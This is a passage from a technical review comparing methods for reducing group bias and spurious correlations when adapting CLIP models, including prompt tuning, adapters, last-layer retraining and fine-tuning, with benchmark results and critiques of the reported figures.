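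where $\lambda$ is how many times an error counts. On Waterbirds with CLIP ResNet-50, Zhu and colleagues found that the error set caught 78.6% of the waterbirds on land, or 44 of the 56. These made up 24.1% of the set, which implies about 183 images in all. If $\lambda = 50$, the 44 images carry 16% of the total weight in the second run, up from 0.9%.

The other 139 or so errors get the same extra weight, whichever group they belong to. JTT also depends on the first network being biased in a useful way. If that network memorises its training set, the error set is empty and the second run is ordinary training. Developers therefore have to tune the first run as well as $\lambda$, normally on validation images with group labels.

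### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) also has two stages, but it keeps the biased network. It trains the whole network in the ordinary way, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group.

Ordinary training on skewed data may teach the encoder to recognise the bird but make the last layer give the background too much weight. Suppose a network extracts one feature for the bird and one for the background, each $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, and the last layer weights them by 1 and 2. A waterbird on land scores $1 - 2 = -1$, so the network classifies it as a landbird. In balanced data the background does not predict the label, so retraining the last layer on such data might change the weights to 2 and 0.2. The same bird would then score $2 - 0.2 = +1.8$.

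Results on the standard benchmarks fit this explanation. Kim and colleagues list an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 at 63.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after ordinary training and 92.9% after DFR on balanced validation images. On CelebA, the scores are 47.8% and 88.3%. DFR scores lower when its balanced images come from the training set instead, with 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA.

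The quality of the features from its first stage limits how well DFR works. Octadion and colleagues got 81.2% on Waterbirds with features from a deliberately simple training set-up. In Kim and colleagues' results on a harder version of CelebA with two shortcuts, gender and age, DFR on training images reached 12.3%, compared with 14.7% for ordinary training. Retraining all the weights reached 71.6% with GroupDRO and 69.6% on a subsample with equal groups, so a shortage of balanced images does not fully explain DFR's failure. The ordinary features may have lacked the information that a new last layer would need.

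DFR assumes that the encoder has already been trained on the task, but applying it directly to frozen CLIP skips that first stage. Kim and colleagues attribute DFR's weaker results with frozen CLIP to this.

### Averaging with the zero-shot model

WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembling) keeps some of the pretrained model's behaviour by averaging its weights with those of the fine-tuned model:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

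The averaged model is zero-shot CLIP at $\alpha = 0$ and the fine-tuned model at $\alpha = 1$. Computing the average requires no group labels, but some are needed to choose $\alpha$ for the worst group.

Zhang and Ré tested the version that averages only the classifier. On CelebA with ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 74.0% for zero-shot CLIP and 11.9% for the linear probe, but averaging the two classifiers raised it to 85.6%. The average probably beat both models because they fail on different groups. The probe mislabels blond men, while zero-shot CLIP has no particular trouble with them.

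On Waterbirds both models rely on the background, and averaging helps much less. With ViT-L/14, the average scored 65.9%, the same as the probe. In Zaazou and Thomas's experiments, WiSE-FT reached 67.0%, between zero-shot CLIP (51.3%) and the fine-tuned model (72.6%). They also built a gender-classification task from photographs, whose training images showed women only in kitchens and men only on construction sites. The fine-tuned model scored 4.9% on this task and WiSE-FT scored 32.7%, both below zero-shot CLIP's 48.3%.

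### Fine-tuning CLIP's projection layers

Two of the best-known fine-tuning methods for CLIP train only the projection layers, which on ResNet-50 hold about 39% of the image encoder's weights. The layers below stay frozen, so the methods can recombine the features from those layers but cannot create new ones there.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) froze both encoders, partly because doing so gave better average and worst-group accuracy on every dataset they tried in preliminary experiments.

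Their method first uses an object detector to list the things visible in the training images, then compares CLIP's accuracy on each class with and without each object to find possible shortcuts. A person then decides whether an object that makes a large difference is part of the class or spurious. On ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 was more than 60 percentage points less accurate on baby pacifiers when no baby was in the picture, and often mistook them for water bottles.

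The training loss uses one contrastive form several times. For an item $i$, let $p$ run over the items that share its label and $q$ over those that do not:

$$-\log \frac{e^{\langle A_i, B_p\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{p'} e^{\langle A_i, B_{p'}\rangle/\tau} + \sum_q e^{\langle A_i, B_q\rangle/\tau}}$$

Yang and colleagues add terms to CLIP's contrastive loss that separate the classes and terms that separate values of the spurious attribute. Each term compares image embeddings with each other or text embeddings with each other. The attribute term for images needs an attribute label for each image, while the one for text needs only a description such as "water background". The attribute terms push a waterbird on land away from a waterbird on water, whereas Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapter pulls such pairs together.

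Their Waterbirds results, with only the projection layers trained, are below as worst-group accuracy, with the average in brackets.

| Training loss | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained CLIP) | 44.9 (90.8) | 34.0 (88.5) |
| Ordinary training | 54.4 (93.5) | 58.1 (96.8) |
| GroupDRO | 73.7 (83.3) | 90.8 (94.1) |
| CLIP's own contrastive loss | 77.1 (81.3) | 89.7 (97.2) |
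| Added terms, attribute in text | 77.5 (84.7) | 89.7 (97.1) |
| Added terms, attribute in images | 77.5 (83.2) | 90.5 (96.9) |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from CLIP's own contrastive loss, which pairs each image with sentences naming its class. The added terms gained 0.4 points on ResNet-50 and at most 0.8 on ViT-L/14. It is unclear why the contrastive loss does so much better than ordinary training, since neither corrects for group size. Yang and colleagues stopped every run where its worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest, so all the trained models also benefit from group labels.

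On ResNet-50, the added terms had more effect on which parts of the image the model seemed to rely on. Yang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most influence a prediction, and scored how well those regions matched the bird. For the worst group, pretrained CLIP scored 0.479. Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss alone cut this to 0.128, even though accuracy rose by 32 points, and the added terms raised it to between 0.499 and 0.587. On ViT-L/14, the contrastive loss alone raised the worst group's score from 0.551 to 0.697, and the added terms raised it only slightly further, to 0.711 and 0.709. Grad-CAM maps are only a rough guide to what a network uses, but the drop on ResNet-50 suggests that higher worst-group accuracy need not mean that the model relies on the bird.

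Yang and colleagues left out CelebA because zero-shot CLIP is no less accurate on blond men. But ordinary training does the most damage on CelebA, so their evaluation lacks an important test. Tests of the second projection method do include CelebA.

This is contrastive feature recalibration (CFR), from You, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*. CFR uses no group labels for training images. It first trains the projection layers in the ordinary way and collects the images they misclassify, much as JTT does. It then pulls each of these images towards its own class and away from the other class, using a contrastive loss close to Zhang and Ré's. The targets for the pull are correctly classified images of the class and a running estimate of the class centre:

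$$c_y \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,c_y + \gamma\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x' \in P} f_\theta(x')$$

$P$ is a random batch of correctly classified images of class $y$, and $f_\theta(x')$ is the projected embedding of image $x'$. Another loss does the same over the whole training set. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 fell from 76.9% to 69.7%, probably because the set of misclassified images is small and easy to overfit.

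You and colleagues report these results for CLIP, again with averages in brackets:

| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT | CelebA, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.6 (94.1) | 52.8 (93.9) | 57.9 (97.6) | 23.3 (94.3) |
| JTT | 61.7 (90.6) | 60.2 (79.9) | 83.6 (97.3) | 75.6 (93.3) |
| CFR | 76.9 (77.6) | 73.7 (81.1) | 88.2 (96.8) | 84.8 (87.8) |
| Yang and colleagues' method, image version | 77.5 (83.2) | 75.2 (80.4) | 89.1 (95.7) | 86.1 (89.3) |
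| GroupDRO, with group labels | 75.1 (83.8) | 84.1 (89.5) | 90.8 (96.4) | 88.3 (91.2) |

On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, CFR nearly closes the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, but mostly by lowering the average. The worst group is at 76.9% and the average is 77.6%, so landbirds on land must be at about 78%, compared with the 93.4% Yang and colleagues measured for pretrained CLIP. The model trained with CFR therefore misclassifies more than a fifth of the easiest images. The result with the ViT encoder is much better, because the average stays within a point of ordinary training.

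CFR's lead over contrastive adapters also depends on the source of the adapter scores. You et al. reported 69.9% for the ResNet-50 adapter on Waterbirds, but Zhang and Ré reported 83.7% and Kim et al. got 82.5% when they ran it, both well above CFR. On present evidence, training 14.8 million projection weights on ResNet-50 does no better for the worst group than training a quarter of a million adapter weights.

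### Adapters against fully retrained networks

Zhang and Ré compared their adapters with methods that retrain a whole ResNet-50. The table adds DFR and GroupCoOp from Kim and colleagues. SSA predicts group labels using a small labelled set, and CNC uses contrastive learning to give groups of the same class similar features.

| Method | Starting model | Weights trained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
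| JTT | ImageNet ResNet-50 | all | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| CNC | ImageNet ResNet-50 | all | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| SSA | ImageNet ResNet-50 | all | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| DFR, balanced validation images | ImageNet ResNet-50 | all, then last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Contrastive adapter | CLIP ResNet-50 | adapter | 83.7 | 90.0 |
| Contrastive adapter | CLIP ViT-L/14 | adapter | 86.9 | 84.6 |
| GroupCoOp | CLIP ResNet-50 | prompts | 84.9 | 90.3 |

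Zhang and Ré describe their adapter as 2.1 points behind SSA on Waterbirds and 0.2 points ahead on CelebA, but the first figure is for ViT-L/14 and the second is for ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 adapter is 5.3 points behind on Waterbirds, and the ViT-L/14 adapter is 5.2 points behind on CelebA.

The two sets of methods differ in their starting weights as well as in how many weights they train. The retrained networks started from ImageNet weights, learned by classifying a thousand kinds of object, including many species of bird, which may help on Waterbirds. The adapters and prompts started from CLIP, which learned from captions and has a different ResNet-50 with a larger final layer. If SSA beats an adapter by five points, the cause could be the retraining, the starting weights or both. The table shows that a small module on frozen CLIP can match a retrained ImageNet network on CelebA, but not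 how either would compare with a retrained CLIP.

### Fine-tuning all of CLIP

Few experiments seem to train every weight of CLIP under a group-robust loss and compare the result with an adapter on the same CLIP. The GroupDRO scores in You and colleagues' table don't provide this comparison, since Kim and colleagues list the ResNet-50 scores among methods that train only a linear layer on the frozen encoder.

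In the closest recent work, Zaazou and Thomas retrain the whole image encoder with a loss aimed at backgrounds instead of groups. Their method relies on CLIP's embedding of a scene being close to the sum of the embeddings of its object and its background. On 300,000 composite pictures, the cosine similarity between the scene embedding and that sum was 0.82 for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same general type.

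The method cuts an object out of its photograph and pastes it onto many random backgrounds. The original encoder embeds these composites, and the average of the embeddings becomes the object's target vector. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to any one background. Training then updates the encoder so that its embedding of the object on any new background is close to that target. Afterwards, a standard linear probe learns the skewed task without any correction for groups.

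With CLIP ViT-B/16, this reached 92.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, against 91.3% for DFR. That difference is within the variation between runs, so retraining the encoder gained almost nothing over retraining the last layer where rare-group images exist. Retraining the encoder did have an advantage when the training set had no rare-group images, which DFR needs to balance the groups. The retrained encoder still reached 91.8% in that case.

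Zaazou and Thomas also fine-tuned the encoder on the same composites with class labels and cross-entropy, to check whether the extra pictures alone explained the gain. Worst-group accuracy was 82.7% with rare groups and 71.4% without, so the pictures account for much of the improvement and the target vectors for the rest. When they replaced the targets with two arbitrary vectors, one per class, the encoder still reached 90.2% on synthetic pictures like those it had trained on, but only 11.7% on real photographs. This looks like an extreme case of feature distortion, since training toward arbitrary targets did not encourage the encoder to preserve what it had already learned.

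The Waterbirds score may overstate the method's benefit, because the composites use the same bird and background collections as the benchmark. On natural photographs of similar-looking bird species, the gain over the original encoder was still more than 10 points. The method requires someone to know that the background is the problem, and it cannot be applied to CelebA, where hair and gender belong to the same person. It also makes the encoder worse at recognising backgrounds.

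Frozen CLIP features seem most likely to fall short on medical images, which look very unlike the photographs CLIP was trained on. On chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, You et al. found that ordinary training with ResNet-50 gave 90.0% average accuracy and 18.5% on the worst group. GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy to 68.3% but lowered the average to 75.0%, while CFR reached 54.4% on the worst group and 62.8% on average. CFR did better with ViT, reaching 64.1% on the worst group and 73.5% on average. These scores don't show whether the frozen features or the training losses limit accuracy.

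Studies that group patients by sex, race or skin type have not settled this either. *Toward Robust Medical Fairness* says FairCLIP, an early debiasing method for medical CLIP models, requires full fine-tuning, which it criticises as expensive and prone to overfitting on small medical datasets, but its own experiments add FairCLIP's loss to prompt tuning instead. On skin images, the largest difference between the sexes in true or false positive rates was 35.6 points with plain CoOp prompts, 31.2 with FairCLIP's loss and 27.3 with GroupDRO. On a small set of retinal images, FairCLIP's loss widened the difference from 52.9 to 54.4 points, while GroupDRO cut it to 32.6. These experiments compare losses on a frozen model, so they don't show whether retraining the encoder would serve patients more equally.

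## How many images and group labels does each family need?

Correcting group bias can require training images, group labels on those images, and group labels on a validation set, a separate set of images that developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Many papers describe a method as needing no group labels when it still uses them on the validation set. Prompt tuning, adapters and fine-tuning hardly differ in the group labels they need, because this depends mostly on a method's training loss and not on which parameters it trains.

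### Labels on the validation set

| Method | What it trains | Group labels on training images | Group labels on validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | any part | yes | yes |
| JTT, CFR | encoder or projection layers | no | yes, to choose settings |
| Contrastive adapter | adapter | no | yes, to choose settings |
| Zhu and colleagues' method (PPA) | probe, prompts or adapter | no | yes, to choose the model |
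| D2CP | visual prompts | no | yes, to decide when to stop |
| GroupCoOp | text prompts | no | yes, to choose settings and to guess the training labels |
| DPT | text prompts | no | no, but someone must name the attribute |

Zhao and colleagues report that Waterbirds has 11,788 images, which leaves 1,199 for validation after the 4,795 training images and 5,794 test images. These include 133 waterbirds on land, so even a method that uses validation labels only for tuning relies on more than twice as many labelled examples of the worst group as the training set contains. Such images can also be useful for training, since DFR scored higher with balanced validation images.

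A smaller validation set would make the choice of settings less reliable. If a model's true accuracy on waterbirds on land is 85%, its measured accuracy on 133 images has a standard error of about 3 points. With a tenth as many images, the standard error would be about 10 points, larger than most differences between debiasing methods.

### Training on a few hundred images

Zhang and Ré tested small training sets by drawing subsets of Waterbirds with the original group proportions. They compared their contrastive adapter with SSA, which retrains a whole ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. With 250 images, the adapter's worst-group accuracy was 25.9 points higher than SSA's. With 100 images, of which only one showed a waterbird on land, the adapter was 42.6 points ahead of SSA and 20.8 points ahead of zero-shot CLIP, while SSA was 17.6 points behind zero-shot CLIP. At least one of the three 100-image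 figures is wrong, because the last two imply a lead of 38.4 points over SSA, but the adapter did far better than SSA with either lead.

The adapter also lost a lot of accuracy with only 100 training images. If the zero-shot baseline was CLIP ResNet-50's 36.6%, accuracy fell from 83.7% on the full training set to about 57%. If it was ViT-L/14's 25.7%, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 47%.

Zhang and Ré credit the adapter's small size. They cite a theorem in which the bound on the gap between worst-group and average error grows with the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it. They estimated this constant at 29.3 for the adapter, well below published values for large networks. But the adapter started from CLIP's features, while SSA started from features learned on ImageNet, so size may not explain the whole difference.

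Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on CLIP ResNet-50, comparing group prompts with a linear probe that also predicts groups. Both methods used true group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with the standard deviation over repeated runs.

| Share of training images | GroupCoOp | Linear probe on groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.7 ± 0.9 | 64.2 ± 5.3 |
| 25% | 77.3 ± 1.8 | 73.2 ± 4.4 |
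| 50% | 80.4 ± 3.1 | 77.0 ± 6.4 |
| 100% | 86.1 ± 0.9 | 85.4 ± 3.0 |

The 5% subset has about 240 images, including three of waterbirds on land. Kim and colleagues attribute the prompts' lead to the language knowledge in the text encoder. This is plausible because a group prompt contains the class name, while a probe must learn each class from images alone. Kim and colleagues also say that the lead widens as the training set shrinks, but it rose from 0.7 points to 3.4 and 4.1, then fell to 3.5. Each of these leads is smaller than the probe's standard deviation, so the clearer advantage of prompts is that their results vary less between runs.

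In both experiments, the subsets kept the skew of the full dataset, so they contained almost no images from the rarest group. By contrast, in *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained prompts on equal numbers of images from each Waterbirds group. One image per group helped only a little. With 53 per group, or 212 in all, worst-group accuracy was 1.3 points below that of their main method. That puts it at about 83% if they used ResNet-50 and 87% if they used ViT-L/14. Kim and colleagues got 67.7% with 240 skewed images. The training methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the number of rare-group images matters much more than the total. Fifty more photographs of waterbirds on land would probably help a developer more than thousands from the common groups.

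### Guessing groups from a model's mistakes

A developer who has training images but no group labels can guess the labels. One common approach is to assume that the images a biased model gets wrong belong to the rare groups. JTT does this with an ordinarily trained classifier, and Zhang and Ré do it with zero-shot CLIP on most benchmarks.

Zhu and colleagues get better guesses by making the classifier more biased on purpose. Let the rows of $Z$ be the text embeddings of the class names. The matrix

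$$\Pi = I - Z^\top (Z Z^\top)^{-1} Z$$

removes from an image embedding $u$ everything that lies in the directions of the class names. A linear classifier trained on $\Pi u$ has to predict the class from what is left, such as the background.

For example, suppose an embedding had just two coordinates, one for the bird and one for the background, each $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. A waterbird on land is $(1, -1)$. Removing the bird direction leaves $(0, -1)$, the same as for a landbird on land. The classifier predicts "landbird", but the true label is "waterbird", so the method flags the image as rare. A waterbird on water becomes $(0, 1)$, and the classifier labels it correctly.

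Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression. If the full model gives the spurious feature a weight $\gamma$, then removing some of the genuine class features changes that weight to

$$\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{r_s^\top r_o}{r_s^\top r_s}$$

Here $r_s$ is the spurious feature and $r_o$ is the contribution of the removed features, each after subtracting what the remaining class features explain. The weight on the spurious feature rises whenever $r_s$ and $r_o$ correlate positively. For example, if the two classes are equally large, the background matches the bird 95% of the time and there are no other features, removing the bird feature raises the weight on the background from 0 to 0.9.

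The biased classifier's loss must also correct for class sizes. Landbirds make up 77% of the training images, so a classifier with little information could label nearly everything a landbird, and the method would then flag waterbirds on water as well. The loss therefore adds the logarithm of each class's share of the data to that class's score during training, and the classifier makes its predictions without these terms.

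With the projection, the mistakes included 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land (80.4%), compared with 44 for JTT and 26 for zero-shot CLIP. The share of mistakes that came from this worst group (precision) was 44.3%, compared with 24.1% for JTT and 15.6% for zero-shot CLIP.

These precision figures are hard to interpret because landbirds on water are also a rare group. If the count covers flagged images of both classes, a perfect detector would flag 240 images and have a precision of only 23.3%. A precision of 44.3% would then mean that the projection method missed at least two-thirds of the 184 landbirds on water. If the count covers only waterbirds, the method wrongly flagged about 57 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water, which is very good.

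The accuracy of the final classifier is better evidence. Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes with the same loss, using group labels guessed with and without the projection. The projection raised worst-group accuracy from 81.6% to 84.3% on Waterbirds and from 70.0% to 91.1% on CelebA. True group labels gave 86.8% and 91.5%.

### Recognising the attribute directly

CLIP can label the attribute if someone names it. Jiang and colleagues compare each Waterbirds image with descriptions such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water", and use the closer one as the background label. With ViT-L/14, the share of correct labels in the least accurately labelled group was 72.0% for Waterbirds, 97.1% for CelebA and 85.3% for MetaShift.

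Methods that don't use the attribute's name did much worse by this measure. Sorting the image embeddings into clusters gave 17.9%, 62.4% and 13.3% on the same three datasets. Treating an ordinarily trained model's mistakes as the rare groups gave 16.1%, 16.5% and 40.3%.

GroupCoOp learns to recognise the attribute from the validation set instead. Kim and colleagues split the group-labelled validation images into two parts and train a single linear layer on one part to predict the attribute from CLIP's image features. They use the other part to set a confidence threshold, choosing the value that maximises the number of correct predictions above it plus wrong ones below it. Training images with predictions above the threshold get the predicted attribute, and the others get a random one. The attribute and the known class together give the group. Earlier work drew the uncertain labels in the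 proportions found in the labelled data, but Kim and colleagues don't, because the validation set's proportions may differ from the training set's.

Zhao and colleagues get the spurious attribute from the visual concepts that D2CP's diffusion model separates. They train an ordinary classifier on these concepts and keep the images it classifies most confidently, on the theory that shortcuts make images easier to classify. For each class, they average each concept's features over these images and measure how strongly the average pushes the classifier towards one class. They use the concepts that score highest for both classes as the spurious attribute and label each image by applying a threshold to them.

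On CelebA, the guessed gender was correct for 92.4%, 79.7%, 98.7% and 50.3% of the training images in the four groups. The last group appears to be blond men, the group that matters most, and its labels were no better than chance. By those figures, about 700 of the 1,387 blond men are labeled correctly, while about 300 blond women are labeled "man". Jiang and colleagues' zero-shot recognition is far more accurate on CelebA, but it must first be given the word "gender".

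### How much label quality matters

The table compares worst-group accuracy with guessed labels and with true labels. Within each row, the training method is the same.

| Source of the guessed labels | Training method | Waterbirds, guessed / true | CelebA, guessed / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot mistakes | GroupCoOp, ResNet-50 | 63.9 / 86.1 | 56.7 / 90.4 |
| Clusters within each class | GroupCoOp, ResNet-50 | 65.1 / 86.1 | 73.1 / 90.4 |
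| Classifier trained on validation labels | GroupCoOp, ResNet-50 | 84.9 / 86.1 | 90.3 / 90.4 |
| Mistakes after the projection | linear probe, ResNet-50 | 84.3 / 86.8 | 91.1 / 91.5 |
| Clusters | DPT, ViT-L/14 | 47.8 / 87.1 | 83.9 / 88.3 |
| Mistakes after ordinary training | DPT, ViT-L/14 | 63.2 / 87.1 | 55.6 / 88.3 |
| Named attribute, zero-shot | DPT, ViT-L/14 | 86.5 / 87.1 | 88.4 / 88.3 |
| Diffusion concepts | D2CP's two branches without XRM, ViT-B/16 | 83.3 / 90.4 | 88.7 / 89.8 |

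The labels don't have to be perfect. DPT lost only 0.6 points on Waterbirds with 28% of the worst group's labels wrong, and D2CP lost about one point on CelebA despite mislabelling half of the blond men. Bad labels can still cause losses of 20 to 40 points. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the guessed labels also replaced the true ones on the validation images, so errors may have affected the choice of model as well as training.

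D2CP's seven-point loss on Waterbirds is harder to explain because Zhao and colleagues report label accuracy by group only for CelebA. Random labels gave 75.3% on Waterbirds and 68.5% on CelebA, so the diffusion concepts do carry information on both datasets.

Label quality hardly mattered on MetaShift. DPT scored 92.3% with cluster labels, 93.8% with zero-shot labels and 92.3% with true labels, and the 1.5-point difference is a single cat image. Zero-shot CLIP already scored 90.8%, so MetaShift is a poor test of how well a method infers groups.

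### Training on text instead of images

Text-only debiasing (TOD), a method from Yang, Jiang and colleagues, needs no training images. They had GPT-4o, a language model, write 1,000 short descriptions each of waterbirds, landbirds, land scenes and water scenes, and told it to leave the surroundings out of the bird descriptions. They then joined random bird and scene descriptions into 10,000 captions, with equal numbers for each group. Each caption's group is known from the two descriptions in it, so nobody has to label it.

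Training then uses the captions in place of images. The frozen text encoder turns each caption into an embedding, and the method tunes a soft prompt for each combination of bird and background. Let $p^*$ be the probability of the right combination and $p_{ij}$ that of a wrong one. The loss is

$$\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{wrong}} \max(0,\; \gamma - p^* + p_{ij})$$

which is zero once the right combination leads every wrong one by the margin $\gamma$. At test time the embedding of a photograph takes the caption's place, and the model returns the bird in the best-matching prompt. This can work because CLIP places captions near the pictures they describe.

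On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, text training reached 87.8% worst-group accuracy when the prompts named both the bird and the background, and 71.5% when they named only the bird. Zero-shot CLIP reached 45.3%. The 71.5% figure is uncertain because the paper lists the same worst-group and average accuracies for ResNet-50 as for ViT-L/14 in this setting, probably through a copying error. With bird-only prompts, the loss on the captions fell during training while the loss on test photographs rose. Yang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the class names, which appear in both the captions and the prompts and make matching too easy.

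The full results, with average accuracy in brackets, come close to those of the contrastive adapter, which trains on thousands of images:

| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 39.6 (77.3) | 75.9 (82.3) | 45.3 (84.4) | 72.8 (87.6) |
| TOD | 84.0 (85.3) | 86.4 (88.3) | 87.8 (88.8) | 85.3 (86.5) |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 (89.4) | 90.0 (90.7) | 86.9 (96.2) | 84.6 (90.4) |

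TOD still uses photographs with group labels. Yang, Jiang and colleagues chose its settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the ordinary validation images, so on Waterbirds it used 1,199 group-labelled photographs.

### When nobody knows the spurious attribute

Nearly all the methods above require someone to know the attribute at some stage. DPT and TOD need its name, and GroupCoOp needs validation images labelled with it. Methods that look for mistakes can find rare groups without the attribute's name, but their developers still choose settings by worst-group accuracy, which nobody can compute without knowing the groups. Choosing by average accuracy would often select the biased model. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, for example, it would favour CoOp over DPT, although CoOp does far worse on blond men.

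Zheng (2026) adds in *SPOT*, a master's thesis on recalibrating CLIP, that group labels guessed from a model's mistakes become fragile when several biases overlap. Labelling by hand also gets harder, because the number of groups multiplies with each attribute. GroupCoOp can handle more than one shortcut and reached 77.8% on the version of CelebA with both gender and age, but it had true labels for both attributes in that test.

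Zhu and colleagues ran one test without validation labels, on BAR, a collection of photographs of six actions. In the training data, each action mostly occurs in one kind of place, such as climbing on a rock wall. BAR has no validation set, so they evaluated the model from the last epoch. With ResNet-50, their method reached 76.8% on the worst group, against 74.4% for zero-shot CLIP and 54.9% for ordinary training. With ViT-L/14, it reached 91.5%, against 81.7% for zero-shot CLIP and 89.0% for ordinary training. The method beat both alternatives with each model, but led the better one by only about 2.5 points.

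Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested the unknown-attribute case more directly with TOD. On CelebA with ResNet-50, they balanced the captions by a randomly picked attribute and chose the settings by average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy, with groups still defined by gender, was 80.7% when the attribute was heavy makeup, 83.9% for chubbiness, 84.4% for age and 85.0% for a big nose, compared with 75.9% for zero-shot CLIP. The mean of these four runs is 83.5%, while the reported mean of 84.1% also includes a run where the attribute was gender itself. So most of the gain on this dataset did not come from knowing the right attribute. The test would be more convincing on Waterbirds, because zero-shot CLIP has a gap of only 6.4 points on CelebA.

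Zheng's proposal is to learn from corrections. A user corrects a few of the model's mistakes on a personal photo album, without labelling anyone's gender or race. The method then adjusts the class embeddings in one step, with no gradient training:

$$W = U\,\text{diag}(G(e))\,U^\top T$$

$T$ holds the original class embeddings, the columns of $U$ are the directions in which the album's image embeddings vary, and $e$ holds the amount of variation in each direction. The function $G$ scales each direction up or down, and the corrections determine its settings. Zheng reports that this raised worst-group accuracy on three face datasets, while common few-shot methods were often unstable and could do worse than the zero-shot model. If there are few corrections, they may not include any from a rare group.

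Prompt selection needs even less. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use no training, labels or attribute names. They take 80 general templates, such as "a photo of a {class}", and compute for each image and template the difference between the highest and lowest class similarity:

$$\sigma = \max_c \cos(u, v_c) - \min_c \cos(u, v_c)$$

SAGE classifies each image using the template with the largest $\sigma$. Ye and colleagues argue that a template affected by a spurious feature gives the right and wrong classes similar scores, so a large difference in scores indicates a good template.

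This argument is weak because $\sigma$ is just as large when the model is confidently wrong. In the paper's proof, a biased model gives the correct class a probability near zero, which would make the difference large. If one template gives a waterbird on land a similarity of 0.26 to "waterbird" and 0.25 to "landbird", and another gives 0.20 and 0.27, SAGE picks the second and misclassifies the bird.

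The idea still works to some extent in practice. On CelebA, templates with higher separation scores had higher worst-group accuracy in all five models tested. These are the average worst-group accuracies over the five models:

| Choice of template | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard zero-shot | 36.7 | 75.3 |
| Average of all 80 templates | 36.2 | 73.2 |
| One template at random | 40.1 | 74.9 |
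| SAGE | 44.9 | 80.6 |

On Waterbirds, SAGE gains 8.2 points over the standard prompt, but a random template alone gains 3.4. With ResNet-50, SAGE scored 41.3%, below both the random template (45.8%) and the average of all templates (48.4%). Ye and colleagues chose one template per image after comparing worst-group accuracy for several numbers of templates, so group labels influenced even SAGE's main setting. With ViT-L/14, SAGE reached 47.8% on Waterbirds, 40 points below TOD's score when TOD is given a named attribute and labelled validation photographs.

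## Does the choice of family matter once the training objective is fixed?

Most comparisons between prompts, adapters and fine-tuning change both the trained parameters and the loss. GroupCoOp trains prompts, but it also balances the groups and learns to predict them, so its lead over a contrastive adapter could come from the prompts, the balancing or the group prediction. The few experiments that keep the loss fixed suggest that the choice of family matters much less than the loss, at least on a frozen CLIP. There is less evidence for methods that train the encoder, and it is less reassuring.

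### The group logit adjustment loss

Zhu and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison with Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), which they presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. PPA guesses the groups from the mistakes of a deliberately biased classifier and then trains a model to predict each image's group. If $h_g(x)$ is the model's score for group $g$ and $\beta_g$ is the group's estimated share of the training data, the loss for an image $x$ in group $g$ is

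$$\ell(g, x) = -\ln\frac{\exp\big(h_g(x) + \tau\ln\beta_g\big)}{\sum_{g'}\exp\big(h_{g'}(x) + \tau\ln\beta_{g'}\big)}$$

At test time the model drops the offsets $\tau\ln\beta_g$ and adds up the scores of the groups in each class.

Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images in Waterbirds, and landbirds on land make up 73%. With $\tau = 1$, their offsets are $\ln(56/4795) = -4.45$ and $\ln(3498/4795) = -0.32$. If the model gives a waterbird on land equal scores for these two groups, and the other two groups are ignored, the offsets lower its probability for the correct group from 50% to 1.6% and raise the loss from $\ln 2 = 0.69$ to 4.15. For a landbird on land, equal scores give a loss of 0.016, so that image hardly changes the model.

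Balanced sampling and the offsets have the same ideal solution. Drawing every group equally often makes the learned probabilities proportional to $P(g \mid x)/\beta_g$, and the offsets lead to the same scores without changing the sampling. PPA, which uses offsets, and GroupCoOp, which uses balanced batches, therefore have nearly the same objective.

Zhu and colleagues offer a proof that PPA's classifier minimises the balanced group error, the unweighted average of the groups' error rates, but the proof has a gap. If the scores $h$ are learned without offsets, the best class is the one whose groups have the largest sum of $\exp(h_g - \ln\beta_g)$. The last step of the proof replaces this sum with the sum of the adjusted scores $h_g - \ln\beta_g$ themselves, which can give a different answer. Suppose the adjusted scores are 5 and 0 for the two waterbird groups and 3 and 3 for the two landbird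 groups. The exponentials sum to 149 for waterbirds and 40 for landbirds, so the optimal prediction is "waterbird". The adjusted scores sum to 5 and 6, so PPA predicts "landbird". GroupCoOp predicts the class of the highest-scoring group, which is "waterbird".

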